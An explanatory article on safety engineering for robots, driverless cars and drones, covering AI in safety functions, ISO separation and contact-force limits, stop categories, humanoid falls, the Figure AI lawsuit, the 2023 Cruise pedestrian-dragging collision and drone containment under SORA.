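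Lithium batteries must pass United Nations tests, including vibration, shock, short circuits and rapid temperature changes, before they may be shipped. Fast charging adds heat. Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility, is intended to run for 90 minutes and recharge in nine, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). To meet that target, its battery must charge about ten times as fast as it drains. If the battery's protective electronics have to disconnect it to prevent a fire, a moving robot must be able to stop safely.

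### Learned software inside a safety function

A camera with a neural network can distinguish people from objects, which the conventional scanner cannot do. Even so, safety engineers have mostly kept learned software out of functions at the higher levels. Andrew Johnston, a functional safety specialist at Imagination Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering that some standards explicitly exclude AI from high-integrity functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but contains little about AI for perception.

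There are good technical reasons for the exclusion. Like the Ariane software, a neural network that overlooks a person in a yellow vest will make the same mistake on every working computer. Running two copies protects against a broken chip but not against this mistake. Two different networks would do better, but they may still make the same mistake if both learned from data with few yellow vests. For such a pair, the β from the contactor example could be high, and there is no established checklist for estimating it.

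Process controls are also less effective for neural networks, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters. Reviewers can examine the training data and test results instead, but showing a very low failure rate by testing alone takes an enormous number of hours.

Leaving AI out can also make a robot less safe. A scanner that watches a plane near the floor can miss an arm reaching across the robot's path at waist height. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list imagines having to defend a decision not to use AI that would have prevented an accident. The contributor also criticises people who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and recommends managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept is valid, even for functions below SIL 1.

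The first international document on the subject is a technical report, TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It asks what the AI does in the system and how well existing methods can assure it. An AI that decides when the robot must brake is in a very different position from one that chooses routes behind an independent protective stop. For assurance, the report has three classes:

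- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but other known methods can make up the difference.
- For Class III technology, no adequate set of methods is known.

A small, fixed decision tree could be in Class I, since an engineer can check every branch. A large perception network would at best be in Class II. The report suggests ways to contain the AI's mistakes, such as supervising it with a simpler component or providing a backup. It also divides AI development into stages, from acquiring data to producing outputs, so that developers can look for errors in each.

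TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a product cannot conform to it as it can to ISO 13849-1. A successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. DIN, the German standards institute, lists three subjects for Part 1 in its entry *Artificial intelligence*: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing or verifying safety functions. A robot with an AI planner and an ordinary laser scanner falls under the second, which is much easier to satisfy because existing standards cover the scanner.

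The ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was still in development in 2026. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry. In June, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) launched a safety system for robots and still called the series upcoming in its technical description of the system. Developers who wanted to use a neural network inside a safety function that year had to negotiate much of the evidence with their assessor.

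### Agility's human detection on NVIDIA Halos

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the safety equipment on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, developed. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if communication failed, which created a new danger. They later added an onboard controller that could intervene when the main software made a bad decision, and a stop that brings Digit to rest under control before cutting power.

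The company still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and it keeps its deployed robots behind barriers. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without them. It will use AI to detect people and then avoid them, stop or sit down. The detection will run on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, part of the Halos for Robotics system.

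Much of Halos applies the methods from the contactor example to a computer chip. A "safety island" on the chip has its own power supply, clock and connections, so fewer failures could disable both it and the main processor at once. Developers can pair different processing units for redundancy, and built-in tests check for hidden faults. NVIDIA counts more than 22,000 such safety mechanisms and describes the island as SIL 3 capable.

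This is strong protection against a faulty chip, but it doesn't help when the chip works and the network running on it fails to recognise someone. Another part of Halos, intended for fixed cameras in a warehouse, addresses this with a monitor that checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images. If the lighting fails, the monitor alerts the safety logic, which then relies on the robot's own sensors. How well this works depends on whether the monitor flags the images that cause errors, and it may not flag a yellow vest in good light as unusual.

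NVIDIA's example for the fixed cameras is an automated forklift that loads trailers. Its own scanners detect the trailer walls as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. The camera system mutes those scanners when it detects nobody in the loading area and restores them when someone enters. If the AI misses a worker, the forklift loses a conventional safeguard it would otherwise have had. An AI that could only add stops would be much less of a problem, because the scanners would still work when it missed someone. The muting design therefore needs far stronger evidence that the AI detects people reliably, even though both designs could use the same network.

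NVIDIA's announcements refer to certificates, inspections and accreditation, which are easy to confuse. The table shows their status in the latest announcements, from June to November 2026.

| Item | Completed | Not yet completed |
|---|---|---|
| Halos Core, the basic safety software | Certification to automotive standards, according to NVIDIA | Industrial certification; the testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting its readiness in June |
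| IGX Thor computer | Inspection of the underlying Thor chip against the automotive standard by TÜV SÜD, another testing company | Industrial certification; the same readiness inspection was under way |
| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland's inspection of the safety concept | Certification of an installed system |
| NVIDIA's inspection laboratory | Accreditation by an American national body | Nothing outstanding, but it does not issue the final product certificate |
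| Digit 5's human detection | Design and public unveiling | Final third-party certification |

NVIDIA's statements about robots are inconsistent. In its technical description, NVIDIA claims that assessments by both testing companies confirm compliance for vehicles and robots. In its press release, it says TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting for "certification readiness". The press release is the better source because it names the products and the stage each had reached.

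The laboratory also warrants some caution because it belongs to NVIDIA and checks whether customers have correctly built NVIDIA's technology into their products. Its accreditation covers competence and impartiality, and an outside certification body makes the final decision. This arrangement can save customers from repeating work on the shared components. But SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) also describes a commercial strategy behind it, comparing the Halos mark to the "Intel Inside" stickers on computers.

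The laboratory is to inspect Digit 5's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before the final certification. A certificate for IGX Thor would not show whether Digit detects people reliably or can sit down quickly enough after detecting them. On 11 November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described safe work around people as a development objective for Digit 5. Agility expects to give the first customers access to the model in the first half of 2027 and to make it generally available by the end of that year. The logistics company GXO plans to start using Digit 4, which works behind barriers, at two more sites in early 2027.

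## Limits on speed, distance and force near people

A protective stop takes time and distance even when every relay works, so it has to begin while the person is far enough away for the robot to stop before reaching them. Where people and robots work too closely for that, the robot has to be slow and soft enough not to hurt anyone it bumps into. Engineers call the first approach speed and separation monitoring, and the second power and force limiting. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, contains a formula for each.

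ISO folded the earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, into ISO 10218 in 2025. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that its contact limits appear unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2. The older document remains the usual reference for these limits.

### Stopping before contact

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that ISO permits between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

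S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, it is 1.6 × (reaction time + braking time).
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, which is its speed times its reaction time.
- S_s is the braking distance, or v²/(2a) if the robot brakes steadily.
- C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it. For a flat field such as a light curtain, it is 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A 30 mm curtain adds 128 mm.
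- Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a robot takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², while a person walks straight towards it at 1.6 m/s. The table gives the distances before C and the two error terms are added.

| | Robot at 2.0 m/s | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking time | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s |
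| Person's approach, S_h | 1.76 m | 0.96 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's reaction, S_r | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking, S_s | 1.00 m | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| Total | 2.96 m | 1.31 m | 0.67 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 2.96 m. At 2.0 m/s, each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 36 cm, because the person and the machine both keep moving.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured the error terms for a depth camera with neural networks that pick out people in its images. Within 4 m of the camera, the most accurate network located body parts to within about 15 cm in depth, and the robot's position was off by about 1 cm. Errors of that size would raise the 2.96 m distance to about 3.1 m. However, the system was slow enough that a walking person could cover nearly 1.4 m before the robot had slowed to a safe speed.

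If the person's speed is not measured, the specification uses 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s once the gap is under half a metre. These values cover walking and arm movements. The standard on approach speeds, ISO 13855, does not consider running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). If someone ran towards the robot in the example at 4 m/s, the robot would have to start stopping while the person was still 5.6 m away.

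### The warehouse limits by the same measure

Negri's warehouse robot may travel at up to 2.0 m/s when nobody is within 2 m, 1.0 m/s when someone is between 1 and 2 m away, and 0.5 m/s when someone is within 1 m. ISO wrote the formula for industrial robots, which are mostly arms fixed in one place, so checking these limits against it applies it outside its intended use. The braking rate and reaction time used in the check are also only illustrative.

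With those reservations, the 2 m boundary is nearly a metre too close. If the robot begins an emergency stop when a person is 2 m away and the person keeps walking towards it, they collide about 0.6 s later, with the robot still moving at 0.9 m/s. Negri's braking-distance rule requires only 1.0 m at full speed, which covers only one term of the formula.

The caps themselves are reasonable. The formula would allow about 1.5 m/s at a gap of 2 m and about 0.8 m/s at 1 m, so each cap is stricter than necessary at its boundary. The problem is that just outside the boundary, the robot may still be moving at twice the cap. A speed limit that fell smoothly with distance, starting at about 3 m, would fit the formula better. Within 0.67 m, the robot would have to move slower than 0.5 m/s or stop.

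The argument for the 2 m boundary is that a robot at full speed needs only 1.2 m to stop for someone standing still, and that most people do not walk into a robot they can see. However, a picker reading a label might walk into one.

### Keeping contact harmless

An arm that passes parts to a worker cannot stay 1.31 m away, so contact with it has to be harmless. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot and the body part, and the spring is the person's soft tissue. The highest permitted speed is:

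v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the robot's speed relative to the person, F is the force limit for the body part, and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The reduced mass, μ, combines the effective masses of the robot (m_R) and the body part (m_H), meaning the share of each that takes part in the impact:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The formula comes from the energy of the collision. The tissue compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, by which point it has absorbed ½μv² of energy. If the tissue is treated as a spring of stiffness k, it stores F²/(2k) when the contact force is F. Setting the two energies equal, with F at the force limit, gives the speed at which the peak force just reaches that limit.

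*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the specification's simplified formula for the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the mass of the arm's moving parts, plus the payload. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg workpiece therefore has an effective mass of 12 kg. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the force limits that ISO adopted. If the arm hits someone's hand or fingers, the force may reach 140 N in sustained contact and 280 N in a brief hit. The sheet gives their stiffness as 75 N/mm, and the specification gives a hand's effective mass as 0.6 kg.

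| Situation | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief hit, hand free to move | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Brief hit, hand resting against something solid | 280 N | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Hand trapped | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

ISO classes contact as transient (brief) if the body part can recoil, and as quasi-static (sustained) if the robot can clamp it against something. Zanella and colleagues give half a second as the upper limit for a brief contact. People tolerate more force for such a short time, so the limit for brief contact is double the limit for sustained contact.

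Duration explains only a factor of two in the table, and the rest of the difference comes from recoil. A free hand moves out of the way and absorbs little of the robot's energy, whereas a hand that cannot move absorbs all of it. *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that ISO lowers the force limit for clamping but does not explicitly rework the energy calculation. It recommends counting the robot's full kinetic energy whenever a body part might be unable to recoil, as in the lower two rows.

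These speeds are also low for real machines. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* calculates 0.26 m/s and 0.32 m/s for brief hits by two commercial arms on a hand that cannot recoil. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives 0.13 m/s and 0.16 m/s for clamping.

Under the same model, contact with the warehouse robot could still be harmful at its slowest speed cap. A mobile robot is likely to hit someone's lower leg, which has a force limit of 260 N for brief contact, a stiffness of 60 N/mm and an effective mass of 75 kg. If the robot is much heavier than the person, the highest permitted speed is about 0.12 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the force would be about four times the limit unless the robot had a soft bumper. The robot therefore has to stop before contact, so separation distance matters more for it than for a light arm.

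### Measuring the contact

The model simplifies the body to a single spring with one point of contact and one direction of motion, and it ignores friction and the way tissue stiffens under load. DGUV therefore expects an integrator to measure the force and pressure of likely contacts on the finished robot, using a fixed device with a spring in place of the body part. The robot has to meet both a force limit and a pressure limit, because padding can reduce the pressure to almost nothing while the force still overloads deeper tissue.

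DGUV tells testers to disregard any limit on speed or force that is not itself a safety function, either by switching the limit off or by assuming the worst the robot could do without it. An AI model's learned habit of moving gently around people would therefore not count in this test, however consistent it was.

The procedure also requires knowing how the robot will move. DGUV recommends measuring again after the program changes, which is practical for an arm that repeats one task for months. A robot with a vision-language-action model may produce a new movement for every instruction, and nobody can measure each one in advance. Its maker would have to find the worst combination of pose, speed and payload and set limits that keep even that combination harmless.

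### Where the pain limits came from

The pressure limits for clamping come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. A device pressed on each spot until the volunteer reported that pressure was turning into pain. The limit for each spot is the third quartile of those thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it. The limits keep contact near the onset of pain, which is generally well below the level that causes injury, but they do not make it painless for most people.

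The force limits have a weaker basis. According to DGUV, researchers took them from a review of 180 publications that looked for forces causing less than minor injury. The doubling for brief contact also comes from the literature, which mostly supports a factor higher than two. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) adds that nobody had checked the stiffness values on people either.

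Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF research institute tested more than 100 people to fill these gaps. Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe the method in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. For impacts, a weighted pendulum struck each volunteer at increasing speeds, in steps as small as 0.01 m/s, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, which kept them from tensing up before the blow. Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle, because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a volunteer could have passed out and fallen.

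The studies proposed a complete set of new limits, but the 2025 edition kept the limits from 2016. Behrens and Zimmermann say that adopting the new limits alone would have been a mistake, because test devices with the old springs would then give wrong results.

### Knives, heads, children and falls

Force limits do little to protect people from sharp objects. On the back of a hand, the pressure limit for clamping can be as low as 190 N/cm². A knife point with an area of 1 mm² reaches that pressure at 1.9 N, roughly the weight of a small apple, and no practical robot could work within such a low force limit. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the specification does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface. If the task requires a blade, the integrator has to shield it or keep people away while it is exposed.

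The force limits for the head are 130 N at the forehead and 65 N at the face, and they do not double for brief impacts. DGUV wants the layout to rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and does not accept contact with the eyes or larynx under any circumstances. An integrator can often prevent head contact by keeping the arm low over a workbench, but an arm at that height might be level with a child's face.

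The data don't cover children either. The Mainz volunteers were adults, and Behrens and Zimmermann designed their measurements around people of working age. There is no good reason to assume that a toddler's hand has the same stiffness or pain threshold as a factory worker's.

DGUV also adds a requirement that the robot must not knock the operator over, but the table of limits has no value for this. A push too weak to hurt someone's chest could still knock them off a stepladder, and the fall could injure them.

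The brakes described earlier engage when power fails. If the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table at that moment, the brakes keep the hand clamped there. DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. It accepts clamping only of the arms and hands, and only where the integrator cannot prevent it entirely.

The collision model does not cover deliberate, lasting contact. Zanella and colleagues mention exoskeletons, rehabilitation and personal assistance, where the robot may hold or support someone for minutes. The risk then depends on peak force and also on how long the load lasts and whether the tissue can recover.

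### Lost productivity

A robot could meet all of these limits by staying still. In a busy aisle, a 3 m zone around each person would keep a warehouse robot slow for much of the day.

Bricher and Müller tested how much time better sensing could recover. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs at the same block. The arm adjusted its speed according to which body part was nearest and how much force that part could take. The best version finished more than 15% sooner than the same arm with a conventional laser scanner, and up to 35% sooner than an arm that always moved at the lowest safe speed. The trial involved one person and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to other work.

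A robot whose scanner cannot distinguish a person from a delivery cart slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell them apart, so that carts can come closer before the robot slows down. The cameras detected a person up to 4 m away, although clothing weakens the signal.

Both ideas save time by relying on recognition. If the system mistakes a worker in thick clothing for a cart, it applies the smaller distance meant for carts. Bricher and Müller found that their networks did not detect the person at all in certain poses, and they stress that their system is a feasibility study, not a certified safety device. The laser scanner cannot make this mistake because it treats everything as a person, which also makes it slower.

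Contact limits can also improve safety by allowing robots to work without fences. Behrens and Pliske argue that people have less reason to bypass safeguards when no fence separates them from their work. A robot that is harmless to touch may therefore be safer in practice than a faster one behind a gate that somebody has propped open.

### Robots in homes

ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots. The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, on personal care robots. Its current edition (ISO, 2014) covers three types in particular: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people.

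A revision was moving into final approval in May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with Jae-Seong Lee. Lee is a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea. He criticises the revision because it covers hazard identification, risk assessment and intended uses but sets no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. For example, an elderly man might lean back to make room for a robot reaching for a cup, lose his balance and get hurt. A force limit would not prevent this injury because the robot never touches him.

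Lee does not think a narrower operational design domain would solve this. In his view, a robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standardised rooms is not really a domestic robot. He also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and objects that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

ISO does publish safety tests for robots under ISO 13482, in a separate document, but each manufacturer decides which tests and values apply based on its own risk assessment. Two companies could therefore test similar robots against different numbers and both follow the document. Like other ISO standards, ISO 13482 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

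Lee's criticism is strongest on limits, because buyers have no common limit on how hard a home robot may press on a child's hand. Copying the table from ISO/TS 15066 would be quick, but its values are for working adults. Repeating the Mainz experiment with children would be hard to justify to an ethics committee, so limits for homes would probably have to come from accident data and body models, with a wide safety margin.

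### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A dispute at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, concerns measured impact forces. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

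Gruendel alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot left a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false, KMJournal reports. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement as of early December 2026.

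If Gruendel's number is correct, the force was far above all the contact limits. Breaking a skull generally takes thousands of newtons, and the limit for the forehead is 130 N. How dangerous the robot is in use also depends on the speed and force its safety functions allow, and on whether those functions were active during the tests. Outsiders cannot check this because Figure has not published the measurements. For industrial robots, DGUV reads ISO/TS 15066 as requiring the supplier to give customers the force and pressure values for each expected contact. A similar rule for humanoids would let buyers compare these values without a lawsuit.

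## What happens when stopping is not safe

Safety scanners, speed caps and force limits all rely on stopping the machine as a last resort. This protects people only if the stopped machine is harmless. A walking robot that loses power falls over, a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a drone without working motors drops out of the sky.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, by the Danish robot arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them.

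| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut the power at once | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control | Off once it is still |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control | Stays on |

In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety controls develop a fault. After such a fault, a controlled stop would rely on electronics that may no longer work.

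wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a German sensor manufacturer, rules out category 2 whenever there is danger. That is correct for emergency stops but too strict for protective stops. Many robot arms wait with their motors on while someone is nearby, and a separate safety function cuts the power if the arm moves.

A Category 0 stop suits an arm bolted to the floor because the base cannot tip over, springs apply the brakes, and the stop does not depend on software. The main precaution is to stay away until the arm is still, since Schneider Electric warns that an axis can coast after the power goes off.

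### Robots that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot stays upright by correcting its balance many times a second. Sensors measure how far it is leaning, and the controller adjusts the ankles or hips, or makes the robot take a step, before it leans too far. ISO calls this actively controlled stability, and its definition covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes some four-legged and two-wheeled robots.

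Suppose a 70 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. If its joints locked while it was leaning by 5°, it would hit the floor about a second later. Its centre of mass would drop by about 0.8 m, releasing 550 J. Under the collision model in ISO/TS 15066, a hand may absorb only about 0.5 J in a brief hit. A person under the robot would absorb only part of the 550 J, but even 1% would be about ten times the limit for a hand. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather, a director at the standards organisation ASTM International, ranks stability as the leading safety concern for humanoids.

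Falling also changes which faults count as dangerous. Suppose a robot's battery disconnects unexpectedly at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in six years of continuous running. A wheeled robot would only stop unnecessarily, which does not count as a dangerous failure, but a humanoid would fall. That fault alone would put the humanoid's protection against falling at performance level a, the lowest grade.

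An emergency stop has the same problem, because the person pressing the button may be standing where the robot will land. One remedy is a controlled crouch, in which the robot sits or kneels before its power goes off. This resembles a category 1 stop, and Agility's Digit robot has a stop of this kind. However, wenglor describes category 1 as cutting the power after a time delay. If a robot needs 2 s to sit down and the delay is 1.5 s, it loses power before it is down. The crouch also needs working joints, balance sensors and a computer, so the safety assessment has to cover these as well as the switch that cuts the power.

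If the robot can no longer crouch, its software may still be able to direct the fall. It could turn the robot away from a person and bend the knees, which lowers the centre of mass and so reduces the energy of the impact. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and reports growing interest in control methods that cope with falls and broken hardware. However, a directed fall is a poor main safeguard because the software has about a second to act, must know where everyone is, and may find no clear direction in a crowded aisle.

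An exclusion zone works even when the robot has no power. A robot 1.7 m tall can land 1.7 m from its feet, so a fence has to be at least that far away, plus an allowance for outstretched arms and any steps the robot takes while trying to recover. Replacing the fence with sensors requires more space. If the robot takes 2 s to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before it finishes. Adding the 1.7 m fall distance, the robot would have to start sitting when the person was 4.9 m away. In a busy warehouse, it would spend much of the day sitting.

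### ISO 25785-1 and the missing standards

No existing standard fully covers balancing robots in factories. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British standards institute BSI about a proposed new standard, explains why. The driverless-truck standard excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. A separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes them.

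ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill this gap. It covers the robot itself, including misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes homes, robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned Part 2 will cover the robot as installed for a particular job.

In mid-2026, Part 1 was a committee draft, under review by the responsible ISO committee before a wider vote. Novanta, a component maker, takes part in the work. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The group wants to specify safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means, so the standard may not prescribe a crouch. DIN lists a parallel European version,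 begun in January 2026.

The European machinery regulation will apply well before the standard is ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports, citing a guide, that none of five ISO documents on humanoids and legged robots had been published by September. Manufacturers can still sell such robots, but they have to use their own risk assessment to justify their protection against falls. Two manufacturers could reach quite different conclusions about how far away people should stand.

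周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that China's industry ministry plans mandatory national standards on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoid robots. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December 2026, is about whether to start these standards projects, so the requirements are still some way off. The ministry also has a broader draft plan with a target date of 2028, described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

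### Pulling over

If a driverless car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, the driver behind may not see it in time. At 110 km/h, that driver needs about 110 m to stop, assuming 1.5 s to react and firm braking. Cutting the driverless car's power is even worse, because the car may coast and be unable to steer out of the way.

Driverless cars need a fallback, the behaviour they switch to when they can no longer operate normally. The fallback should bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that this term refers only to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that it need not be the condition with the least risk.

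The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) described its cars' graded fallbacks in investigation reports it filed with California's utilities regulator. A car with a minor fault could finish its shift, while one with a more serious fault could complete its trip under tighter limits or pull over. If part of the main driving system failed, a backup would slow the car gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. If the whole main system failed, the car would brake quickly in its lane. Faults that left the car less capable therefore led it to attempt easier manoeuvres, but these could leave it stopped in a worse place.

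### The Cruise collision of October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were side by side when a traffic light in San Francisco turned green. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

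The table follows the reconstruction that Exponent produced for Cruise. Times run from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The car's software sends its first braking command |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
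| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the movement, and traction control activates |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The car first stopped for a twentieth of a second. If it had stayed there, the woman would still have been severely injured, but it would not have dragged her along the road at up to 12 km/h.

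Two errors set the car moving again. First, the software classified the collision as a side impact. It worked out where the impact had occurred from the last positions it had tracked, but the pedestrian was lying so low that the lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. Second, a mislabelled lane edge on its map prevented the software from recognising that the car was already in that lane.

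Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Better pedestrian recognition might not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The software was wrong about where she was. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. The check that stopped the car was designed to detect a mechanical problem, and without it the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

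The investigators and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her only by braking the instant she landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car's own acceleration left it too little time. It sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The investigators and Koopman do not disagree about the second movement. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

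In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for repeatedly blocking traffic and emergency crews may have been one reason the company programmed them to move immediately after a collision. He recommends that a car wait for a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to move. The car in the dragging incident requested remote help but did not wait for it. Operators connected within 5 s, but the car was already pulling over by then. Waiting would have kept it in the lane for a few more seconds, which is a minor drawback after hitting someone on a city street, though the choice would be harder on a motorway.

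Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a software recall covering 950 vehicles, which changed the collision detection so that the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet, and it later created the post of chief safety officer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, in part because, the department said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, investigated Cruise vehicles encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. The recall and the suspension applied only to Cruise and set no general rule on when a driverless car may move after hitting someone. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

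### Keeping a failing drone over empty ground

A multirotor drone, which hovers on several propellers, cannot safely stop its motors in the air. If they stop at 100 m, it hits the ground about 4.5 s later at roughly 160 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Aviation authorities therefore control where it can come down.

The usual method in Europe for drone flights of intermediate risk is the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sets out the current version. Its target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The operator divides the area into zones:

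- The flight geography is the space for normal flight.
- The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that enters this space must return to the flight geography or land safely.
- The ground risk buffer is a strip of ground around the contingency volume. A drone that leaves the contingency volume should come down within this strip.

Containment means keeping the drone within these zones. The adjacent area is beyond the buffer, and a drone that flies away might crash there. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, EASA considers the operation out of control and expects emergency procedures at once, such as cutting the motors.

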